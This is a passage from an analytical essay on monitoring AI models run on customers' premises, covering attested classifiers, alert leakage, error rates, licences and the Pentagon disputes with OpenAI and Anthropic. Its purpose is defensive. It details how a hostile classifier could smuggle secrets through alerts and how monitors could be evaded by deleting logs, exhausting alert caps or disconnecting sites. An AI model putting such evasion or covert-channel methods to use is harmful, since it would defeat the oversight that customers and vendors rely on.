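The same rules limit the promise that nobody at AWS can read customers' text. Bedrock has no operator access "subject to the model-specific abuse and CSAM detection detailed below", where CSAM means child sexual abuse material. For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. The page doesn't mention AI Factories. If the exception applies there too, AWS staff would have to read flagged conversations on the customer's premises or send them elsewhere. Sending them elsewhere would contradict Anthropic's diagram.

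These rules have also changed quickly. In early June, AWS described Bedrock's abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review, and said it might share classifier metrics, but no text, with model makers. Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock a few days later. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to agree to human review and to their prompts and outputs being sent to Anthropic, whereas text sent to earlier models had stayed within AWS. By November, AWS kept the text and no longer shared it with model makers. AWS had also removed the statement about sharing classifier metrics, though it may still have been sharing them.

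A bank that buys an AI Factory should therefore specify in its contract every field of every alert, who receives each alert, and whether anyone from AWS may read a flagged conversation and, if so, from what location.

### Proving which classifier is running

A contract depends on trust, and both sides have reason to want more. The customer fears that the classifier will do more than they agreed, and the developer that somebody will replace it with one that never raises an alarm.

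Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, argues that technical guarantees can serve both sides. Tetali leads the team at OpenAI that builds private infrastructure. The talk covers remote attestation and also confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of a machine so that the machine's operator can't read the program's memory. At a law firm, they could work together like this:

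1. The developer and the firm agree on a version of the classifier, and both record its hash.
2. The classifier starts in a sealed compartment on the firm's premises. The firm's key server releases the key to the stored conversations only after attestation confirms that the agreed version is running.
3. The classifier decrypts the conversations inside the compartment and scores them.
4. A small separate program, which works as a gate, lets a signal out only if it has the agreed form.
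5. The developer's computer also checks the attestation, to confirm that the agreed classifier is still in place.

The last step would reveal whether somebody had switched off the classifier. That fault went unnoticed for nearly a year in Anthropic's checks on its contractors. The site could also send a signed daily count of the conversations the classifier read. If the site handled 10,000 conversations and the classifier read only 200, requests are not reaching it as they should.

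Attestation covers the classifier but not the history it reads. An administrator who controls the storage could delete incriminating conversations before the nightly analysis, and the correct classifier would find nothing. To detect such deletions, the classifier can link the records in a chain by storing each conversation with a hash computed from that conversation and the previous hash. It keeps the latest hash inside the sealed compartment. A missing conversation breaks the chain, and the classifier can report the break without knowing what the conversation contained.

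Tetali lists several problems with designs of this type: trust boundaries, operational trade-offs, appeals, incidents and software updates.

A customer using an AI Factory still has to trust AWS, which designed the security hardware. Sealed compartments also make the system harder to operate. If the classifier crashes on a certain document, engineers can't look inside the compartment and have to diagnose the fault from error codes and made-up documents.

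Appeals are difficult because only the customer can see the evidence. Suppose OpenAI suspends the law firm after several "cyberattack, high severity" signals. The lawyers had pasted attackers' code into conversations about a client that had been hacked. OpenAI can't read those conversations, and the firm's duty of confidentiality prevents it from sharing them without the client's permission. The firm could describe them instead, but a real attacker could give the same description.

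During an incident, the vendor may need the content within hours. A signal might show that someone is attacking a company through the model without naming the company, so the vendor can't warn the victim. The designers could include an emergency key, but then the vendor could read customers' text, and a court or a thief could try to use the same key. If there is no emergency key and a customer loses its own, nobody can read the evidence.

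Every update changes the classifier's hash, so the firm's key server will reject the new version until somebody approves it. If attackers have found a phrase that gets past the old version, they can keep using it until then. The firm could avoid this delay by setting its server to accept any version the developer signs. But attestation would then confirm only what the firm already knew, that the developer chose the classifier.

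### How much a warning can reveal

A signal with sixteen categories and four severities has 64 possible values, so it carries at most six bits of information. But a real alert usually includes more fields, and each one adds information.

| Field | Possible values | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 16 | 4 |
| Severity | 4 | 2 |
| Account label at a firm with 300 users | 300 | 8.2 |
| Minute of the day | 1,440 | 10.5 |
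| Confidence score to three decimal places | 1,000 | 10 |

Together these fields can carry almost 35 bits, and most of those bits come from fields that don't describe the misuse. The vendor doesn't need a confidence score to three decimal places, and it needs an account label only if it acts against individual accounts.

Even a short, truthful alert can disclose a secret. If a law firm that normally triggers no alerts sends ten about cyberattacks in one afternoon, the vendor can guess that one of the firm's clients has been hacked. The same ten alerts from a security company would reveal very little. The number of bits sent is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of the harm.

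The number of bits is more useful for judging how much a hostile classifier could leak. Suppose the firm has 10,000 conversations a day and its gate allows at most ten alerts. If the vendor can tell which conversation each alert came from, the choice of conversations also carries information. Choosing ten out of 10,000 gives about 111 bits, and ten alerts of six bits each add 60, for a total of about 171. The firm can reduce this total by sending less detail.

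| What the vendor receives | Most that ten alerts a day can carry |
|---|---|
| Each alert, linked to its conversation | About 171 bits |
| A daily total for each category and severity | About 39 bits |
| A daily total of all alerts | About 3.5 bits |

Limits on the size of a signal protect long documents well but do little to protect a secret that is only a number, such as the price in a takeover bid. Fourteen bits are enough to identify any one of the 16,384 whole-cent prices from €0.01 to €163.84. A classifier built to steal the price could send it in three alerts. The vendor could learn it in one day from the daily totals for each category and severity, or in five days from the number of alerts alone.

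There is no evidence that any vendor has built such a classifier. However, a vendor that can change the categories can learn about customer content without hiding anything in the alerts. If it adds a category called "takeover bids", it learns from each alert in that category that the software has flagged content about a takeover bid. The vendor could also keep the name "financial crime" and widen the category to include confidential bids. A government could order either change.

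More ordinary pressure to widen the categories may come from a company's own rules. Anthropic says its new system looks for signs of serious misuse and gives cyber and biological weapons as examples. Bedrock's abuse detection is much broader, since it covers any violation of the terms of service of AWS or the model's developer. Many such violations have nothing to do with catastrophe. A customer that agreed to on-site inspection because of biological weapons may not want to report an employee who breaks a minor rule.

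A published list of categories helps if it defines each category and gives examples of what falls inside and outside it. The vendor can publish this list without releasing the classifier, which attackers could use to practise evading detection. Anyone can then see when a category changes, and customers can compare their experiences. But the list only describes what the vendor intends the classifier to flag. A classifier is usually a trained model, so even an expert with its weights can't easily tell everything it will flag.

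The customer can learn more by testing each update. It can run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same month of stored conversations and have someone read those that the two versions score differently. If the new version marks twelve conversations about a corporate takeover as cyberattacks, the customer can refuse the update and ask for an explanation. The test would miss a classifier triggered by a phrase that doesn't appear in that month's conversations, such as the code name of a future deal.

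Customers can keep checking for leaks after installation. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs send alerts to the customer, so if there are ten a day, a person can compare each one with the conversation that triggered it. A "cyberattack" alert from a conversation about share prices would stand out. Someone using alerts to smuggle out content could avoid such mismatches by waiting for genuine alerts and changing only the severity, leaking two bits per alert. To prevent this, the customer could remove severity from the alerts or have a second classifier from another supplier set it.

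If the site sends only daily totals, a warning about an agent breaking into a hospital arrives too late to stop it. A cap on alerts creates a different weakness, because an attacker could use up the day's ten alerts with harmless text that triggers the classifier, then begin the real attack. The gate should therefore keep recording alerts for the customer after it reaches the cap, and notify the vendor that the site has exceeded it.

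A similar compromise could work for approving updates. The customer could let the vendor install urgent improvements within existing categories at once, provided that somebody checks a sample of any alerts the old version would not have raised before the site sends them out. New categories, and changes to the definitions of old ones, would wait for the customer's agreement. A customer with something to hide could delay those changes, but it could not turn off detection it had already accepted.

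### The computing cost of reading everything

An on-premises site has a fixed number of chips, so inspection takes up capacity that the customer's staff could otherwise use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish figures with their announcements for how much computing their inspection requires. As a rough estimate, a classifier as large as the model would add 20% to 33% to the computing work if it read every conversation once, because reading a finished text is three to five times as fast as writing it. On a fully used rack of 72 GPUs, that is the work of 14 to 24 GPUs. A classifier a tenth of the size would need about two.

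The share is higher for work such as reviewing contracts, where the prompt is long and the answer short. Most of the model's work is then reading, which is faster than writing, so the classifier's work is larger by comparison.

Searching for patterns across conversations takes more computing if the classifier has to reread old text. Suppose a small classifier adds 2.5% to the computing work when it reads everything once. If it reread the last 30 days of conversations every night, it would read each one 30 times and add 75%. Much of this could run while the office was empty, but the site would still need the capacity.

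Software can save computing work by writing a short note about each conversation and rereading only the notes. If a note is a hundredth as long as the conversation, 30 nightly readings add less than 1% to the computing work. A larger classifier can then read the full text of the few conversations whose notes look suspicious. The notes lose detail, so they may omit a clue that seemed unimportant on the first reading. They also summarise what people wrote, so they are content and the site has to protect them as carefully as the conversations.

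### Errors that the vendor cannot examine

The two announcements do not give error rates either. If ten conversations in a million involve serious misuse, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, only about one in 110 of its alerts would be correct. A bank with 10,000 conversations a day would get about ten false alerts daily.

The bank can check these warnings by reading ten conversations a day, but a vendor that receives only "cyberattack, high severity" can't. If the vendor suspends an account after every such warning, nearly all its suspensions will be mistakes. Waiting for a pattern of warnings would still lead to mistakes, because an employee whose normal work resembles an attack will also trigger them repeatedly.

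Anthropic's search of contractors' conversations flagged 62 transcripts for possible help with biological weapons. Anthropic could dismiss them because it had the text. With only the signals, it would have had no way to rule them out.

The customer can label each alert "confirmed", "false" or "unclear". The vendor can count these labels for each category and software version without seeing the flagged text. If false alerts about malicious code triple after an update, the vendor knows which version to withdraw and which category to examine. The vendor still has to find out why the classifier made the mistake, perhaps by using an invented conversation that causes the same one.

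Such verdicts cover only the alerts that occurred. Customers have good reason to complain about false alarms, which waste their time and may lead to them losing access, but they can't complain about misuse that nobody noticed. If the vendor adjusts the classifier only in response to complaints, it will keep making the classifier less sensitive. The classifier will then miss more misuse while its measured accuracy improves.

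The vendor can partly correct for this with test attacks. It writes conversations that contain known kinds of misuse, mixes them into the traffic at the site, and counts how many the classifier catches. If the classifier catches all of 300 varied tests, the vendor can be 95% confident that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of attacks like them. The tests have to look like real conversations, or the vendor will learn little about how well the classifier catches real attacks. The tests also show the customer that the classifier is working, and the vendor can run them without customer content.

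Test attacks can cover only methods that the vendor already knows. If a classifier misses a case of misuse in the vendor's own cloud, the vendor may be able to read the conversation after a victim reports it, and can then train the next version to recognise the method. On a customer's premises, the conversation stays with the customer. Replacing the names won't always make it safe to share, because the dangerous part may be a laboratory method or working malicious code. Software on site could retrain the classifier on the conversation and send back only the new weights, but weights can retain passages from their training text.

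Experience from the cloud will help with attacks that look the same everywhere, but less with an insider at a chipmaker who describes a theft using the company's own project names and abbreviations. The customer's security team is better able to recognise that conversation, but may have no reason to open it if the classifier doesn't flag it.

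## Who acts on a warning when the customer is the suspect or the site is disconnected?

A warning stops misuse only if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that person works for the customer. This works much better when the customer is a victim of theft than when it is causing the harm itself.

### Outsiders with stolen access

In autumn 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of the company's AI tools. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software, to get an AI coding tool. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the exposed credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the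 engineer worked on and with whom.

In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer and a "coding assignment" that contained malware. Binance's security software did not detect the malware, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. On 20 October the attackers used this employee's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' devices. On one of them they found permission to install software on Binance's systems. They waited nine days, then used stolen credentials to run the program that started the theft.

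Binance acted on the warning it had in June. If the AI tool had raised an alert on 20 October, the company would have had nine days to respond, with billions of dollars at stake. So when an outsider has stolen access, an alert sent only to the customer is likely to lead to action if the customer sees it.

Attackers who have taken over engineers' computers may be able to read the alert first, or delete it. Employees may also keep quiet about an attack. The security executive Ori Segal, quoted in UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, points out that to report a fake interview, the victim has to admit to looking for another job on a work computer. Segal advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such an incident. A customer can send urgent alerts to a phone outside its ordinary network. If the vendor receives a copy and sees no reply within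 an hour, it can call the customer's security chief.

### Insiders

Anthropic says its customers have long monitored insider risk and now want help doing the same for AI agents. If an engineer at a chipmaker uses the model to prepare designs for a rival, the chipmaker is the victim, so its security team will probably act on the alert. The team can compare the alert with door records and ask the engineer's manager about it.

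A customer company may not act on a warning if the suspect runs its security team or earns it a lot of money. It also has less reason to act openly when the victim is someone else. Suppose a bank employee uses the bank's model to break into a hospital. The bank might dismiss the employee quietly to avoid a scandal, and the hospital would never learn who had been in its network.

A partial remedy is to send each alert to two people who do not report to each other, such as the head of security and the head of internal audit, so that neither can suppress it alone. The customer loses no privacy because both already work there, but this doesn't help the hospital if both prefer to stay silent.

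### The customer's case for reading its own alerts

Regulated companies want alerts to go to their own staff, who are already cleared to read confidential material. Giving an outside company access to that material means notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts. A law firm that shows a privileged document to an outsider may also weaken its client's right to keep that document out of court.

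Eight members of a risk group for the largest American banks helped Anthropic define who holds the data and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Another customer praised the design for giving it control over what happens after the system detects something.

A customer that controls the response to warnings can choose to do nothing. If a company's directors have told staff to use the model against a competitor, the alert will reach people who gave the order or whose jobs depend on those who did. They can mark it as a false alarm. A vendor that tunes its classifier on customers' verdicts would then make it less sensitive to the kind of misuse it had detected.

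Nobody has published figures on how often organisations misuse the on-premises AI systems they buy. Most banks and law firms have licences and reputations to lose, so misuse is probably rare. But an organisation that can afford its own AI data centre can do more damage than a lone thief, and an alert sent only to the customer will almost never stop the customer's own misuse.

### Other people who could see the evidence

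OpenAI has proposed the least intrusive answer, in which the developer also receives each alert's category and severity. A guilty customer can then no longer hide the alert, but it can still give a false explanation in an appeal that OpenAI cannot check.

An independent auditor could settle such disputes by reading the flagged conversation on site and telling the vendor only whether it showed misuse. Similarly, when police seize a lawyer's files, American courts sometimes appoint an outside lawyer, called a special master, to remove privileged documents before investigators see the rest.

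Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement includes an auditor of this kind, although companies bring in outsiders after something has gone wrong. Binance commissioned independent reviews of the theft, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Anthropic planned to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. Both companies were willing to be investigated. The contract has to grant the auditor access before there is a suspect if the auditor is to be useful against an unwilling customer, and the customer should not be able to choose or dismiss the auditor alone.

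The site could also keep its conversations in a sealed log that nobody can open without somebody else's consent. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a suitable method in 1979. It splits a secret key into shares, so that a chosen number of them together reveal the key. A simplified version for three holders works like this:

1. The key is a number, say 50. A computer picks another number at random, say 7.
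2. It gives the customer 50 + 7 = 57, the vendor 50 + 2 × 7 = 64, and the auditor 50 + 3 × 7 = 71. It then erases the original numbers.
3. Any two holders can recover the key. The customer's and vendor's shares differ by 7, so the key is 57 − 7 = 50.
4. One share alone reveals nothing, because for every possible key there is a random number that would have produced that share. (This holds exactly in the real method, which uses very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.)

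With this arrangement, the vendor and the auditor can together open the log against the customer's wishes, but neither can open it alone. A separate key for each conversation prevents one investigation from exposing every conversation. The vendors' announcements do not include a log with shared keys either.

A customer could still destroy the disks. The vendor would learn that the evidence was gone but not what it contained. The loss might justify ending the contract. A government could also order the vendor and auditor to hand over their shares if both fell under its laws. A Turkish bank worried about American courts would therefore want an auditor outside the United States.

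An alert from a disconnected site reaches the developer only when somebody carries it out. The customer would normally control that delivery, so an auditor would have to visit with a key share and collect the signed record of alerts. If visits are three months apart, misuse can continue for up to three months before any outsider learns of it.

### What the vendor can do without reading anything

A vendor can limit what the model can do for the customer even if the vendor cannot tell who is guilty. Most ways to do this require a network link or physical access.

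| Action | Vendor-operated site | Disconnected site |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Works quickly while the vendor controls access | Only people on site can do it |
| Refuse updates | Works slowly | Works slowly |
| Let a licence expire | Works | Works if the hardware enforces the limit |
| Limit models or customers in advance | Works | Works |
| Remove the equipment | Needs entry to the building | Needs entry to the building |

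Suspension is the most precise of these, because it can stop one account and leave everyone else working. In an AI Factory, staff use AWS accounts and reach the system through its parent Region, so AWS could cut access there. AWS's published answers do not cover what happens if the customer disconnects the link to the Region. If the machines kept answering requests from inside the building, a customer that expected a suspension could delay it by disconnecting first.

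A vendor that refuses to supply updates puts pressure on a customer but doesn't stop misuse immediately, because the existing model keeps working. Old security flaws also stay unfixed, which could make theft easier. A vendor that suspects misuse would do better to withhold new models but keep supplying security fixes.

A vendor can use an expiring licence to cut off a site that has no network connection. The vendor delivers the model's weights encrypted, with a licence that lets the site's security chip unlock them for a limited time. If the vendor refuses to renew the licence, the chip stops unlocking the weights when it expires. With a 90-day licence, a vendor that decides on a random day to cut the customer off waits 45 days on average. A 30-day licence reduces the average wait to 15 days but requires about twelve deliveries a year instead of four. A late courier could then leave a customer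 such as a hospital without its system.

The customer might turn the clock back to keep an expired licence valid. The chip can count tokens instead of time and stop after, say, two billion, since a counter that only goes up is easier to protect than a clock. This limits how much misuse is possible, but the vendor can't predict when an unrenewed licence will run out. A gentler design would switch the site to an older, weaker model when the licence ends.

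A vendor can choose which customers and models to supply for any site, because it decides before delivery. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the earlier Mythos 5 went to selected security partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. Amazon's December list of Claude models for AI Factories does not include Mythos.

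Vetting is limited because customers can change while the model stays on their premises. A company can get new owners, for example, or a ministry a new minister. For a disconnected site, a vendor would have to combine careful selection with a short licence, since it could do little else quickly.

Removing equipment is the slowest response because the customer controls access to the building, and an angry customer may refuse entry without a court order. If the security chip enforces the licence, withholding the next renewal has most of the same effect without a site visit.

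### The Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

Defence departments have the strictest secrecy and the power to define what counts as lawful use. If a developer's classifier flagged mass surveillance to the US defence department, the department might reply that it had approved the programme. The developer and the department would then disagree about whether the surveillance was misuse, even though the classifier had identified it correctly.

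In late February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement covering classified systems with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The department may otherwise use the models for all lawful purposes.

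OpenAI limited the deployment to the cloud so that it could run its own safety software, including classifiers it can update. It dealt with the outsider problem by having some of its engineers and safety researchers get security clearances and take part. The company says this arrangement lets it verify independently that the department respects the limits. If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

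The agreement also keeps the models off edge devices (computers in the field, such as those on a drone). OpenAI argues that a cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need such devices. This argument does not extend to surveillance, which can be done from a data centre. To guard against surveillance, OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers, its staff, the contract and the law.

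On 2 March OpenAI announced added language that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use the service.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of an earlier contract between OpenAI and the department called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The report draws on documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. A separate document shows both sides agreeing to a version with the same number on 6 February, three weeks before the announced deal. OpenAI says the clause comes from a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer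 confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

The Intercept received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't establish which account of the clause is right. The answer matters here because a model's own refusals still work when nobody outside can monitor it. A customer that obtains a model trained to refuse less removes that safeguard, and alerts can't replace it.

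Anthropic had a different arrangement. According to its court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and six months later demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department rejected those two and, in March 2026, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

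In court, the government argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation or send a harmful update. According to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", could not see the military's prompts, and could deliver updates only if the government and its cloud provider approved them. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter Claude once it was on government systems, but was concerned about future updates.

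Anthropic's position made it a less threatening supplier, but the company also couldn't check whether the Pentagon kept to the two restrictions. A later filing, described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), says Anthropic has no visibility into its models after the Pentagon deploys them. Its remaining safeguards were the contract and whatever it had trained Claude to refuse.

The courts have not agreed on whether a supplier may build in such refusals. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one version of the supply chain label. The judge found that the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic was not "consistent with a genuine fear" of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one, under a different law. Under that law, a supplier can count as a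 risk if it may "manipulate" a product, whatever its motive. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fitted that description.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the court's reasoning could reach ordinary commercial features, so a supplier that can cut off service for non-payment or push a software update might also count as a risk. An AI Factory can do both by design. The dissenting judge thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive acts. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

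OpenAI's December offer falls between the cloud service it described in February and the edge devices it ruled out. The models run in the customer's building, but the customer does not operate the machines, so someone outside can still update the safety software.

The AI Factory is a separate commercial product that relies on AWS, whereas the defence agreement relies on OpenAI's own software and cleared staff. The AI Factory's launch did not change the terms of that agreement. A government that wanted both would have to negotiate who runs the classifiers on site, who may update them, and whether OpenAI's cleared researchers can enter the building.

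### The fear of a remote off switch

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

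Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it considered the order a mistake but obeyed it. Other Claude models stayed available, and commercial customers have since regained access to Fable 5.

DataRobot (2026), which sells software for running AI on customers' own equipment, used the event in its marketing the following month. It described a government directive that cut off an unnamed, widely used model overnight, with "no warning, no transition period, and no recourse". DataRobot profits when customers fear such cutoffs, but its description fits what happened in June.

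Moving the machines into the customer's building would not have solved the problem, because the directive applied to people wherever they were. The first organisations to show interest in on-premises Claude are Turkish and Brazilian, so an identical order could affect nearly all of their staff. AWS and Anthropic would have to comply, and AWS has the means to cut access. Customers might want a disconnected site because it could keep running until its licence expired, and governments might forbid it for the same reason.

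Customers also worry about the developer's motives. In September 2025, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that two senior US officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons. Anthropic's ban on "domestic surveillance" did not define the term for law enforcement. The officials were in a dispute with the company, so their suspicion proves little about its motives. But a vague rule makes it hard for customers to predict when they will lose access, or to show afterwards that the vendor treated them unfairly.

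A contract can reduce this risk by listing the grounds for suspension and requiring notice, except in an emergency. It can also require the vendor to suspend one account before a whole site, and to send the dispute to the auditor within a few days. The approval rule that Anthropic described for classified systems goes further, because the government could reject any update it did not trust. But a bank with the same veto could also block an improved classifier.

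No contract between a customer and a vendor can override a government order like the one in June. A hospital that could not function without its model would need a second model whose weights it holds itself. It would also need to test that model regularly on real work, because it might have to switch at short notice, even late on a Friday afternoon.
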